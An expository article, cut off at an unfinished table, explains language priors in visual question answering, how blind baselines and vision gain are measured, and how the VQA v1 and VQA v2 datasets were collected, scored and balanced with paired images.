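# Visual question answering datasets that require the image: the VQA benchmark and its language-prior problem

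## What does it mean for a question to require the image?

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a natural-language question about it, such as "What is the mustache made of?", and returns a short answer. The woman in the photograph for this question wears a mustache made of bananas, so the right answer is "bananas". Someone who heard only the question would probably say "hair". The example comes from *VQA* (2015), by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, which set out the open-ended form of the task and released a dataset of about 760,000 questions, now called VQA v1.

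Much of the work joining vision and language at the time was on image captioning, in which a system writes a sentence describing a picture. The creators of VQA thought this was a weak test, because a system could produce a reasonable caption from a coarse reading of the scene and statistics about which words tend to follow which. In *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*, Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) described a program that only reuses existing captions. It finds training photographs that resemble the new one, collects the captions people wrote for them, and returns the caption most similar to the rest. Human judges rated 21.6% of these captions as good as or better than captions people had written for the new image. More advanced systems reached only 27.3%.

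Captions are also hard to score, since people disagree about what a good one should mention. Most VQA answers are a single word, which a program can compare with the answers people gave. And a question can pick out any detail ("What kind of cheese is on the pizza?"), so what the system has to find is not known in advance. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, makes this last point but says captioning could in principle test image understanding equally well.

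The VQA benchmark depends on its questions needing their images. "VQA: Visual Question Answering" asked for questions that common sense alone could not answer, but most questions depend on the image only in part.

### The language prior

The language prior is P(A | Q), the distribution of answers A given only the question Q, across all the images people ask it about. An example from the founding VQA paper is "What color is the banana?", for which "yellow" is a good answer even without seeing the image.

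The condition on Q matters because a dataset can contain "yes" and "no" in equal numbers and still have answers that are easy to guess from the question, if "yes" is nearly always right for some questions and "no" for others. Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that in VQA v1, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing".

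Now suppose that a guesser knows every one of these distributions and never sees an image. On a question q it must name some answer a, and it will be right with probability P(a | q). Naming the likeliest answer is the best it can do. (Choosing at random among several answers only averages their chances, and an average cannot exceed the largest.) Averaged over questions, with P(q) for the share of the dataset that question q makes up:

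best blind accuracy = Σ_q P(q) · max_a P(a | q)

Many free-form questions occur only once, so counting answers does not give a reliable estimate of P(A | Q). Researchers instead group questions by their opening words or train a model on question text alone. Sampling error aside, either method gives a lower bound on the best accuracy achievable without the image, because it may not use all the information in the question. For example, grouping by "What color" ignores the fact that a question is about a banana, which could improve the guess.

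Accuracy counts only the top answer. To describe the whole distribution one needs entropy, written H and measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a single question it is −Σ_a P(a | q) log₂ P(a | q). H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question, and H(A | Q, I) is what remains when that person also sees the image. The information the image adds is the difference:

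H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I)

If the image determines the answer, H(A | Q, I) is zero and the image supplies all of H(A | Q). Sometimes the image leaves the answer uncertain, and people looking at the same picture may answer "white", "tan" or "off-white".

Suppose a dataset asks for the color of a banana in 100 images, and the color is clear in every image. The banana is yellow in 90 and green in 10. A blind guesser that always answers "yellow" scores 90%. The entropy of the answers is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the image adds only 0.47 bits of information. If the two colors were evenly split, the guesser would score 50% and the image would add a full bit.

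| Answers on 100 images | Best blind accuracy | Information from the image | Most that looking can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 yellow, 10 green | 90% | 0.47 bits | 10 points |
| 90 yellow, 5 green, 5 brown | 90% | 0.57 bits | 10 points |
| 50 yellow, 50 green | 50% | 1 bit | 50 points |

Splitting the rare answers between green and brown doesn't change the accuracy of a guesser who always says "yellow", but it leaves more uncertainty to resolve by looking at the image.

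*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) uses the example "What color is the sky?" A model can reasonably expect the answer to be "blue", as long as it revises that expectation after seeing the image. The prior becomes a problem when the model still answers "blue" for a photograph of a sunset.

### Blind score, sighted score and vision gain

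Real models are not perfect guessers, so researchers measure what they do. The blind score is a model's accuracy when it receives the question, and any answer options, but no image. The sighted score is its accuracy with both, and the vision gain is the sighted score minus the blind score. In *HumanVQA* (2026), for instance, a range of models answered the same 960 items twice. They scored 49–60% blind and 57–94% sighted. (Some of them cannot run without an image, and received a plain gray one.)

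How much seeing the image improves accuracy depends on the questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, on ten kinds of material. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, average accuracy rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it. On MedXpertQA-MM, which asks multiple-choice medical questions, it rose from 41% to 43%. The gain also depends on the model. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), it ranged from 16 to 45 points across models on one benchmark.

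Ahmed and colleagues warn against treating the vision gain as a measure of the information in the image. One reason is that the gain can be negative. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which gave image input to the language model GLM-5.2, reports a gain of 24.4 points on questions about spatial relations and a loss of 14.1 points on questions about the relative reflectance of surfaces. An image can't add less than zero information, so the loss reflects how that system handled the images.

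A model can also gain information from the image without becoming more accurate. Suppose that half of the banana photographs come from kitchens, where every banana is yellow, and half from markets, where 80% are. A model that can recognize only the setting gains about 0.11 bits of information about the answer, but "yellow" is still its best answer in both settings, so its accuracy stays at 90%.

Comparing a model's loss (how badly it predicts a text) with and without the image comes closer to the quantity in the formula. *Multimodal QUD* (2026) does this for the questions readers ask about scientific figures, but notes that the model's calibration also affects the difference in loss.

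### Knowledge of the world and habits of a dataset

A model that cannot see the image can still answer correctly, either from knowledge of the world or from regularities in the dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. A language model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without a picture because refrigerators are all about the same height and it has read about them. By contrast, over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos of indoor scenes, have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another vision benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that involve one. A model cannot learn these patterns from general reading, only from the dataset itself or from others made in the same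 way.

One way to tell the two apart is to test a text-only model on the questions without training it on them, then train it on some and test it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues found that such training raised the score without images by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, it made almost no difference (−0.7 points), even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Success without the image on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge.

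In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) found supposedly visual questions that could be answered without the image. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" requires only general knowledge, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. The researchers also suspected that some models had seen test items during training and memorized them.

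The banana prior probably reflects both facts about the world and how the dataset was collected. Most bananas on sale are yellow, but the exact share of "yellow" answers in a dataset also depends on which bananas people photograph and what they think is worth asking. The distinction matters when a model is used on new images, because knowledge about refrigerators still applies in a new kitchen, but a habit of answering "2" may not. Both kinds of prior undermine a test of vision in the same way, since a correct answer does not show that the model used the image.

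### A dataset that allows guessing, and a model that guesses

A high blind score shows that a dataset can be answered without images. People often infer that the model also ignores the images it is shown, but the score comes from a run without images, so it doesn't measure what a model does when given one. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that a model trained on partial input is a different model from one trained on the full input. Testing a model trained with images by removing them does not fully solve this problem, because its training may not have included inputs without images.

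Suppose two models are tested on the 90 yellow and 10 green bananas from the earlier example. The first doesn't use the images and always outputs "yellow", which scores 90%. The second uses every image but misclassifies one banana in ten of each color, so it also scores 90%. That is no better than the best possible score without images, even though the second model's answers come entirely from the images. The two models differ on the green bananas, where the first scores zero and the second scores 90%. They would also differ if each question kept its correct answer but was paired with a banana photograph drawn at random from the set. The first model would still score 90%, while the second would drop to about 76%.

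The clearest evidence that the inference can fail comes from natural language inference, a text task in which a model judges whether a premise supports or contradicts a hypothesis. Models that see only the hypothesis do well on some datasets for this task. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, created 600 examples by taking ones that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model got right and rewriting the context so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the full input still mostly used the context, even though the hypotheses in its training data often gave away the label. It gave the new label more than 70% of the time for nearly every type of change, though only 42% of the time when the label went from neutral to entailment.

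The evidence on images is more mixed. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) examined 263 questions that VQA v1 asks about at least 25 images each. For 56% of these questions, an early model gave the same answer on at least half of the images. This repetition doesn't prove that the model ignored the images, since a perfect model would also answer "yellow" for 90 of the 100 bananas. The early model was slightly more accurate than usual on questions where it repeated itself about half the time. Elazar and colleagues swapped images at random in VQA v2, the 2017 successor to VQA v1. Two later models, BLIP and ViLT, changed their answers 65.1% and 63.6% of the time, compared with about 89% when the question was swapped instead. In a hand check of 25 image swaps, the old answer was still right in 4, which would explain a little under half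 of the unchanged answers; the rest look like guesses. *Perceptual Score* (2021), which measures how much accuracy depends on each input, concluded that models mostly ignored the image on yes/no questions.

The suspicion is reasonable. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the lowest training loss a model can reach while ignoring images is above the lowest possible loss by exactly H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I). Ignoring the image adds 0.47 bits to the loss per question with the lopsided bananas, compared with a full bit with the even split, so a skewed dataset puts little pressure on a model to use the image. They separately define how much a given model uses the image as the average difference between its answer distributions for the right image and for another image that could go with the same question. This difference is zero only if the image never changes the answer distribution.

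A low blind score doesn't rule out trivial patterns in a dataset either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a dataset can contain trivial patterns that appear only when both parts of the input are present, so a blind test cannot find them. Grounding means basing the answer on the part of the image that the question is about, and a model can need the image without doing this. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on questions about whether a named object is present. Without any image, accuracy fell to near chance. But with only the object blacked out, one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still said "yes" 94% of the time, down from 99%. With the object replaced by something unrelated, the six models tested said the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases. Those models were using the image,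 but the rest of the scene was often enough for them to say "yes".

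## How was the 2015 VQA dataset built, and how much of it could be answered without the image?

VQA v1's creators tried to make the image necessary for answering through the pictures they chose and the instructions they gave question writers. But in their own tests, a network trained only on the text of questions and answers scored 50.39%, about seven points below the same network with images.

### Collecting questions and answers

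Agrawal and colleagues used 204,721 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that usually contain several objects. They also paid workers to compose 50,000 clipart scenes by dragging figures onto a background. The clipart library had 20 human figures with movable limbs and eight facial expressions, 31 animals, and more than 100 objects. The clipart scenes were meant to let researchers study reasoning about a scene without first having to recognize what was in a photograph.

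Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. In pilot studies, the researchers asked for questions that would be hard for a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and the robot version produced the most interesting and varied ones. The final instructions described a robot that could already name and locate every object, recognize the scene, and identify colors, textures, poses and facial expressions. They included the line "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" Each question had to be easy for any human looking at the picture, and answering it had to require the picture. Three different workers wrote a question for each image. Later writers saw the earlier questions and read that the robot already knew those answers, which pushed them to ask something else. This produced 614,163 questions about photographs and 150,000 about clipart.

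The instructions did change what people asked. *Visual Dialog* (2016), which describes a later dataset of conversations about images, notes that many VQA questions ask about small details, often in the background, such as which program is running on a computer. But the imagined robot could see everything and was weak at reasoning, whereas a real program can answer from memorized common answers without using the image at all. Question writers can do little to prevent this, because someone who asks for the color of one banana doesn't know what color the bananas are in the rest of the dataset.

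Ten other workers then answered each question while looking at the picture. The researchers asked them for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and 89.32% of the answers about photographs were a single word. About 38% of the questions about photographs had yes/no answers and 12% had numerical answers. The ten workers gave an average of 2.7 different answers per question. Three more people answered each question without seeing the picture.

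### How an answer earns credit

Because several answers can be right, the metric counts how many of the ten people gave the same answer as the system:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Three matches therefore earn full credit. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the scoring program converts answers to lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits before comparing them. The answers must then match exactly. Agrawal and colleagues decided against using word vectors to measure similarity in meaning because they often group together words such as "left" and "right".

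The official program adds a step that slightly changes the result. It leaves out each of the ten people in turn, scores the answer against the remaining nine, and averages the ten scores. This makes machine scores comparable with human ones, because one of the ten people can only be compared with the other nine. Suppose three people gave the system's answer. In seven of the ten rounds all three are still there and the score is 1. In the other three rounds only two are left, and the score is 2/3:

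0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9

An answer scores 30% if one person gave it, 60% if two did, 90% if three did, and 100% if four or more did. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about how some vegetables are being cut. Four people wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife", so "diced" scores 100%, "cubed" and "squares" score 60% each, and "with knife" scores 30%.

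This rule raises a guesser's score when people disagree. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering*, enough people gave each answer to more than 13% of the yes/no questions about photographs that either "yes" or "no" earns full credit. "Yes" was the majority answer to 58% of yes/no questions, but always answering "yes" scored 71% on them. A score of 50% without the image therefore doesn't mean that a system guessed the majority answer half the time.

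Under the same rule, even a perfect system would score below 100%, because for over 59% of "why" questions, no three people gave exactly the same answer. When asked why they would say a woman in one picture is strong, five of the ten people answered "yes".

VQA v1 also has a multiple-choice version, with 18 options per question. The correct option is the most common answer from the ten people who saw the image. Three options are guesses by people who did not see it, included so that a system could not pick the correct option by common sense alone. Ten are the most popular answers in the dataset, starting with "yes", "no", "2", "1" and "white". Without these, a system could identify a yes/no question by finding "yes" and "no" among the options. The rest are correct answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

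### The blind tests of 2015

Agrawal and colleagues tested people and networks with different parts of the input missing. These are their results for open-ended questions about photographs, in percent:

| | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People, question and caption | 57.47 | 78.97 | 39.68 | 44.41 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |
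| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer for the question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Network, image only | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Network, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Network, question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

The scores come from different parts of the data. Those for people given only the question, or the question and image, are from the "test-standard" questions, which the public leaderboard also uses. The network scores are from "test-dev", a set for development and debugging, and the caption score is from 3,000 training questions about 1,000 images. The use of two test sets probably makes little difference to the comparison between people and networks, since the network with images scored 58.16% on test-standard, within half a point of its test-dev score.

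The best network has two branches. One processes the question word by word with an LSTM, a type of network that retains information from earlier in a sequence. The other takes a list of image features from VGGNet, a network already trained to classify photographs. The system multiplies the two branches' outputs element by element, and a classifier then picks one of the 1,000 most common answers in the dataset. The question-only network has no image branch.

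Seeing the image improved people's accuracy by 42 points and the network's by seven. The network gained 13 points on "other" questions but only two on yes/no and number questions. People given a caption instead of the image gained nearly 17 points, which made them about as accurate as the network with the image.

### Why a blind network beats blind people

The question-only network scored almost ten points higher than people who couldn't see the image. People have far more knowledge of the world, but they hadn't seen the dataset's answers, while the network had trained on about 370,000 of its questions.

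On yes/no questions, people who answered without seeing the image did slightly worse than a rule that always answers "yes". On number questions, they scored ten points lower than a rule that gives the most common answer for each type of question. In one published example, "How many bikes are there?", three people who saw the picture answered "2", and three who didn't guessed "3", "4" and "12". Those guesses are reasonable, but "2" is the most common number in the dataset, and a network learns that quickly.

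On the remaining questions, the most common answer for the question type scored only 9%, compared with 21% for people and 30% for the network. The network must therefore have used more of the question than its opening words. It also chose from answers that were common in the dataset, worded as people usually wrote them, while a person with the right idea could lose credit for an unusual wording. The common answers are also peculiar to the dataset. For example, "wii" (the games console) occurs slightly more often than "elephant".

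The same thing had happened on DAQUAR, a smaller dataset of questions about indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained a network without images that got 17.15% of the answers right, while people without images got about 8%. Their network with images reached only 19.43%. They suggested that the network without images had learned patterns resembling common sense, such as that a tea kettle is often on the stove. But one of its wrong answers was closer to memorization. It answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?" because the question had appeared only once in training, about another image, and the answer there was 6.

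Agrawal and colleagues concluded from people's low score on questions without yes/no answers that common sense was not enough and that visual information was critical. The first conclusion is well supported, but a test on people who have never seen the dataset can't show how well a system trained on it could answer its questions without the image.

Many of the multiple-choice questions could also be answered without the image. The question-only network scored 55.88% on them, compared with 62.70% for the network with images. The wrong options included guesses from people who hadn't seen the image. These can mislead someone relying on common sense, but the network also used the dataset's statistics.

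### Which questions the image helped with

Agrawal and colleagues also broke the results down by the first words of the question. For this they used a simpler network that takes as input the common words in the question and its first three words, but otherwise ignores word order. It scored 48.09% without images and 52.64% with them.

| Question begins | Share of questions | Network, question only | Network, question and image | People, question and image |
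|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is | 13.84% | 23.57% | 34.28% | 73.68% |
| How many | 10.28% | 43.78% | 40.33% | 86.32% |
| Is the | 10.16% | 70.76% | 69.87% | 95.67% |
| What color | 8.98% | 33.37% | 43.53% | 86.06% |
| Is there | 3.60% | 86.50% | 86.37% | 96.43% |
| Why | 1.20% | 16.24% | 13.94% | 21.50% |
| What sport | 0.81% | 37.96% | 81.12% | 95.59% |
| What animal | 0.53% | 23.12% | 59.70% | 92.51% |

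Adding the image more than doubled the score on "what sport" questions, from 37.96% to 81.12%. It did not improve the score on "is there" questions, and the score on "how many" questions dropped by more than three points.

People who saw the photographs scored 86% on the counting questions, so the photographs contained the answers, but the network couldn't extract them. Its image features describe the scene as a whole, which is enough to recognize a tennis match but not to count the spectators. A small gain from adding the image can therefore result from weak vision as well as from a strong language prior, and the 2015 networks had both problems.

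The survey *Visual Question Answering* calculated that answering "yes" to every "is there" question scores 85.2%, almost as much as the network scored with or without the image.

The overall score also depends on how common each question type is. "What sport" makes up less than 1% of the questions, so the 43-point gain there adds only about 0.35 points to the total. The loss on "how many" subtracts about as much. The survey calculates that if a future system improved by 15 points on questions starting with "Is" and "Are", its total would rise by 5 points, but the same improvement on "Why" and "Where" questions would raise it by 0.6. The survey recommends averaging the scores for each question type instead, so that rare and difficult types count as much as common ones.

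### Where the predictable answers came from

Some of the regularities are facts about the world. Elephants usually have two tusks, both in the dataset and outside it. The question "What color are the trees?" appears 73 times in VQA v1, and the majority answer is "green" for 70 of them.

Others depend on which photographs are in the collection. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) found in *Yin and Yang* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "white" to 23% of those starting with "What color are the". Tennis surely makes up less than 41% of the sport played in the world, so the figure presumably reflects how many tennis photographs COCO contains and how often people asked about the sport in them.

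A less obvious cause is that the question writers were looking at the image. People rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias and credit *Yin and Yang* with the observation. In their most extreme example, a system that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" scores 87%.

A dataset's prior can come almost entirely from people's decisions about when to ask a question. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a clock tower, and writers ask "Is there a clock tower?" for ten of those and for one of the other 9,900. "Yes" is then the right answer to ten of the eleven questions, or 91%. If they asked it for every photograph, "yes" would be right 1% of the time.

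This probably helps explain why people did so badly without the image. Someone who knows that clock towers are rare, and doesn't consider why anyone would ask about one, will answer "no". On "is there" questions, people scored 72.48% without the image, while always answering "yes" would have scored 85.2%.

In *Visual Dialog*, the people writing questions couldn't see the image. They had read only a one-line caption and asked questions to picture the scene. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers they received, compared with 61.40% in VQA. The datasets also differ in other ways, since *Visual Dialog* questions were part of a conversation and the answers could be longer. Still, the lower share is what one would expect if seeing an image leads people to ask about things that are in it.

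Visual priming also affects counting. Goyal and colleagues found that "2" is the right answer to 39% of questions starting with "How many". In the dataset's list of common answers about photographs, "2" appears about 80,000 times and "0" fewer than 9,000 times. Zero is rare because people mostly ask about things they can see. If the objects and photographs were paired at random, the answer would nearly always be zero.

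People's choice of what to ask about can also make "no" the likely answer. Zhang and colleagues studied the yes/no questions about clipart scenes. Twenty-two test questions started with "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18%. Many of the scenes have trees full of leaves, but people asked about leaves when the trees were bare.

The clipart library also made some answers predictable. It had no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" and "Is the door open?" was always "no". The answer to "Is it daytime?" was always "yes". Counting the answers reveals this pattern, which someone writing a single question could not have noticed.

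To test how well simple counting works, Zhang and colleagues built a table that paired the first four words of each training question with their most common answer. For a new question, the program returns the answer listed for its first four words, or "yes" if they are not in the table. This scored 75.11% on the clipart yes/no questions, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes". A neural network given the whole question but not the scene scored 78.90%, so the first four words were enough to achieve most of its gain over always answering "yes".

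### Did networks that saw the image use these priors?

In 2016, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh analyzed the behavior of three networks: the one from the original VQA paper, one with attention (a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of an image that seem relevant to the question), and the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which also used attention.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found that the two networks with attention gave the same answer on at least half of the images for 42% and 40% of the recurring questions, compared with 56% for the oldest network. The oldest network always answered "snow" to "What covers the ground?" This was always correct because people had only asked the question when there was snow on the ground. The photographs contain plenty of grass and sand, but these questions can't show whether the network would recognize them.

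The researchers also gave the networks the image with only the first part of the question, adding words in order. After half the words, the oldest network's answer was already final for 40% of questions. For the other two, the figures were 49% and 45%. When the question was "How many different directions are the benches facing?", one network answered "2" after only "How many" and kept that answer as the remaining words were added. The most common human answer was "3", but enough people had written "2" for the network to score 90%.

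The test shows how much the networks relied on a question's opening words, which are also the words that best predict the answer without an image. Settling on an answer early doesn't prove that a network is ignoring the image. After "What type of surface", a network given a photo of a man standing on grass may already have enough information to answer.

In another test, the researchers replaced either the image or the question with an average of all images or questions. Restoring the real question changed the answers about 40% more than restoring the real image did. They took this as a sign that the system relied more on the question than on the image. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect system would have to change most of its answers when given the real question.

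For each test question, they also found the most similar combinations of question and image in the training data and measured how far the correct answer was from the answers there. The greater the distance, the less accurate the networks were, with correlations of −0.62 for the two older networks and −0.47 for the challenge winner. For example, the oldest network gave the wrong color for some green safety cones. Its training data included cones and the color green but no green cones, and the cones in the closest training examples were orange.

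For a more direct test, the survey *Visual Question Answering* used COCO photographs with and without people and asked whether there was a person in the picture, so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. It used three wordings, with 38,514 questions for each. A version of the 2016 challenge winner that combined several networks scored 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, although it scored about 83% on the yes/no questions in VQA v1. Recognizing a person is among the easier tasks in computer vision, and the survey suggests that biased training data is a likelier explanation than an inability to learn the task.

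They also asked the same system which sport people were playing, again in three wordings. It scored 33.6% on "What are they doing?", 78% on "What are they playing?" and 86.4% on "What sport are they playing?" All three wordings covered the same seven sports. The more specific wordings narrow down the possible answers without the image, and the system seems to have relied on that.

The survey reports scores from a simpler network that show how the prior overrode the image. The network gives each answer one score from the words and one from the image, adds them, and picks the answer with the highest total. For "Are there any people in the picture?", the words contributed 8.50 to "no" and 8.23 to "yes", so the image had to favor "yes" by more than 0.27 to change the answer. In one photograph, the image contributed 2.57 to "no" and 2.71 to "yes". The totals were 11.07 for "no" and 10.94 for "yes",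 so the network answered "no". In another photograph, the image favored "yes" by 0.67, and the network answered "yes".

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh point out that the behavior they found is in some sense correct, because the networks had matched the statistics of their dataset, as training rewards them for doing. They left open whether the field needed new kinds of models or a dataset with different biases. VQA v2 changed the dataset by giving most questions a second, similar image with a different answer.

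## Does giving each question two images with different answers remove the prior?

If every question came with two images that have different answers, a model that never saw the images could answer correctly at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues tried this with clipart in 2015, and Goyal and colleagues then used photographs to make VQA v2. This made the prior much weaker in both datasets but did not remove it, partly because some questions have no suitable second image. On VQA v2, a network that was not given the images still scored 43%.

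### Why each question needs its own balance

Goyal and colleagues point out that a blind model could still exploit question openings if the dataset were balanced more simply, by adding or removing questions until "yes" and "no" were equally common. In VQA v1, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing".

Suppose a dataset has 190 clock questions and 480 questions about standing men. "Yes" is the right answer to 186 of the first group and 149 of the second, or 335 of the 670 questions, so someone who always says "yes" scores 50%. But someone who says "yes" to the clock questions and "no" to the others gets 517 right, or 77%, without seeing any images.

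The entropy of the answers, H(A), is one bit here, the maximum for two answers. But a blind model is given the question, so its performance is limited by H(A | Q), which is only 0.68 bits even if the model uses only the opening words. For the image to matter, the answers to each question have to vary.

### What perfect pairing implies

Take a question q with two images, I and I′, whose correct answers are a and a′. The two answers differ. A blind model receives only q, so if it always gives the same answer to the same question, it gives one answer b for both images. That answer can equal a or a′ but not both:

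(1 if b = a, otherwise 0) + (1 if b = a′, otherwise 0) ≤ 1

The model is right on at most half of the images. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs where it is right on both images, is zero.

A blind model can easily reach 50% on yes/no questions, because either answer is right for one of the two images. For a question such as "What is on the bed?", it has to guess one of the two correct answers, so it would usually score well below 50%.

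A model that answers at random is still right on no more than half of the images on average, but it can give different answers to the same question. If it picks yes or no with equal probability for each image, it gets both images right in a quarter of the yes/no pairs. For those questions, 25% is therefore a useful baseline for pair accuracy, as well as zero.

Ordinary accuracy only loosely constrains pair accuracy. A model that is right on half of the images has a pair accuracy of zero if it is right on exactly one image in every pair, and 50% if it is right on both images in half of the pairs and neither in the rest. In general, a model that is right on a share x of the images has a pair accuracy of at least 2x − 1 and at most x.

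If each of the 90 yellow and 10 green bananas from the earlier example were paired with one of the other color, there would be 100 of each, and the best accuracy possible without seeing the image would fall from 90% to 50%.

### Editing clipart scenes

Zhang and colleagues used the yes/no questions about clipart scenes in VQA v1. They showed workers a scene and a question and asked them to change the scene so that the answer reversed. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The researchers asked for the smallest possible change, so that the two scenes would differ in little except what the question was about.

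The researchers requested edits to 17,760 scenes and received 15,623. Workers said the other edits were impossible, usually because the clipart library lacked something they needed, such as rain. Ten new people then answered the question for each edited test scene, and their most common answer was not always the one the editor had intended. As a result, 20.48% of the scenes in the balanced test set still had no partner with the opposite answer, compared with 92.65% in the original test set.

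Zhang and colleagues compared a blind network with two that saw the scenes. One received a description of the whole scene. The other reduced each question to a short form such as (cat, in, room), located the matching pieces of clipart, and used the features of those pieces and their surroundings. Both read the objects, positions and poses directly from the clipart files, so neither had to recognize anything in a picture. These are the results in percent:

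| | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Pair accuracy after training on original data | Pair accuracy after training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.90 | 63.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Question and whole scene | 78.49 | 71.03 | 3.20 | 23.13 |
| Question and relevant objects | 79.20 | 74.65 | 9.84 | 34.73 |

In both accuracy columns, the networks were trained and tested on the same kind of data. The best network scored only 0.3 points more than the blind one on the original data, but 11.3 points more on the balanced data. The blind network's 63.33% was slightly worse than the 63.85% for answering "no" every time, so it had apparently learned nothing useful from the wording of the questions.

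The training data mattered as much as the test. The best network, trained on the original data, scored 68.08% on the balanced test, about two points more than a blind network with the same training. The architecture could use the scene, but training on the original data did little to encourage this. After training on balanced data, the same network scored 72.80% on the original test, compared with 79.20% after training on the original data, so learning the prior helped on that test.

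The pair accuracies are low for a task that requires no object recognition. The best, 34.73%, is about ten points above coin tossing. At that pair accuracy, the network was right on at most 67% of the paired scenes, so its overall accuracy of 74.65% must have come partly from unpaired scenes and partial credit. The networks trained on the original data did far worse than coin tossing because they usually gave the same answer to both scenes in a pair.

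### Finding partners for photographs

Workers could not edit photographs in this way, so Goyal and colleagues had them look for a second photograph instead. The procedure had three steps:

1. A program represented every photograph by the activations in the second-to-last layer of VGGNet, which roughly summarize what is in the picture. It then found the 24 photographs closest to the original one.
2. A worker saw these 24 photographs with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different.
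3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the new correct answer.

Workers had to pick a photograph for which the question made sense, meaning that the question's premise was true of the photograph. For "What is the woman doing?", the photograph had to show a woman. Otherwise, the question would have had no proper answer. Workers had to pass a test on this rule.

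Picking pairs from similar photographs makes them harder for a network to tell apart, because the two images look much alike in the features that many networks of the time used. But Zhang and colleagues had expected pairs of photographs to differ more coarsely than pairs of edited clipart, so they would be easier to tell apart once a system could recognize the objects.

For 22% of the questions, about 135,000, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the relevant object was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases the answer they needed was rare, as with "What color is the banana?", where the worker had to find a banana that wasn't yellow. For "Is the woman flying?", there may be no photograph in COCO with a different answer. Letting workers scroll through more photographs would have helped with some questions but cost more.

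These gaps are unlikely to be random. A second answer is hardest to find when the answer is the same for nearly every photograph, so pairing probably worked least well for the questions with the strongest priors.

For another 9% of questions, the most common answer was the same for both photographs, because people disagreed or the worker had chosen the new photograph badly. Including the questions that have no second photograph, roughly a fifth of the image-question combinations don't belong to a pair with different answers, about the same share as in the clipart dataset.

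The finished dataset is nearly twice the size of VQA v1's photographic part. The VQA website lists 443,757 questions for training, 214,354 for validation and 447,793 for testing, and a file that records which questions are paired.

Goyal and colleagues sampled 60,000 questions from each version and grouped them by their opening words. The average entropy of the answers within a group was 56% higher in VQA v2. The split between "yes" and "no" was much closer to even. For questions starting "What sport", "baseball" narrowly replaced "tennis" as the most common answer, and frisbee, skiing and soccer also had larger shares. The 56% increase reflects how hard it is to guess the answer from the opening words. It does not measure the change in H(A | Q) for complete questions, which the pairing directly affects.

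### How much the scores changed

Goyal and colleagues trained several networks on each version and tested them on the validation questions. The third row of the table below shows results for networks trained on half of the VQA v2 training data, about as much as VQA v1 has, to separate the effect of balance from the effect of size. The 2015 network is the one released with VQA v1. The co-attention network weights words in the question as well as parts of the image, and MCB won the 2016 VQA Challenge. Figures are accuracies in percent, except in the last column.

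| | Always "yes" | Question only | 2015 network | Co-attention | MCB | MCB's vision gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
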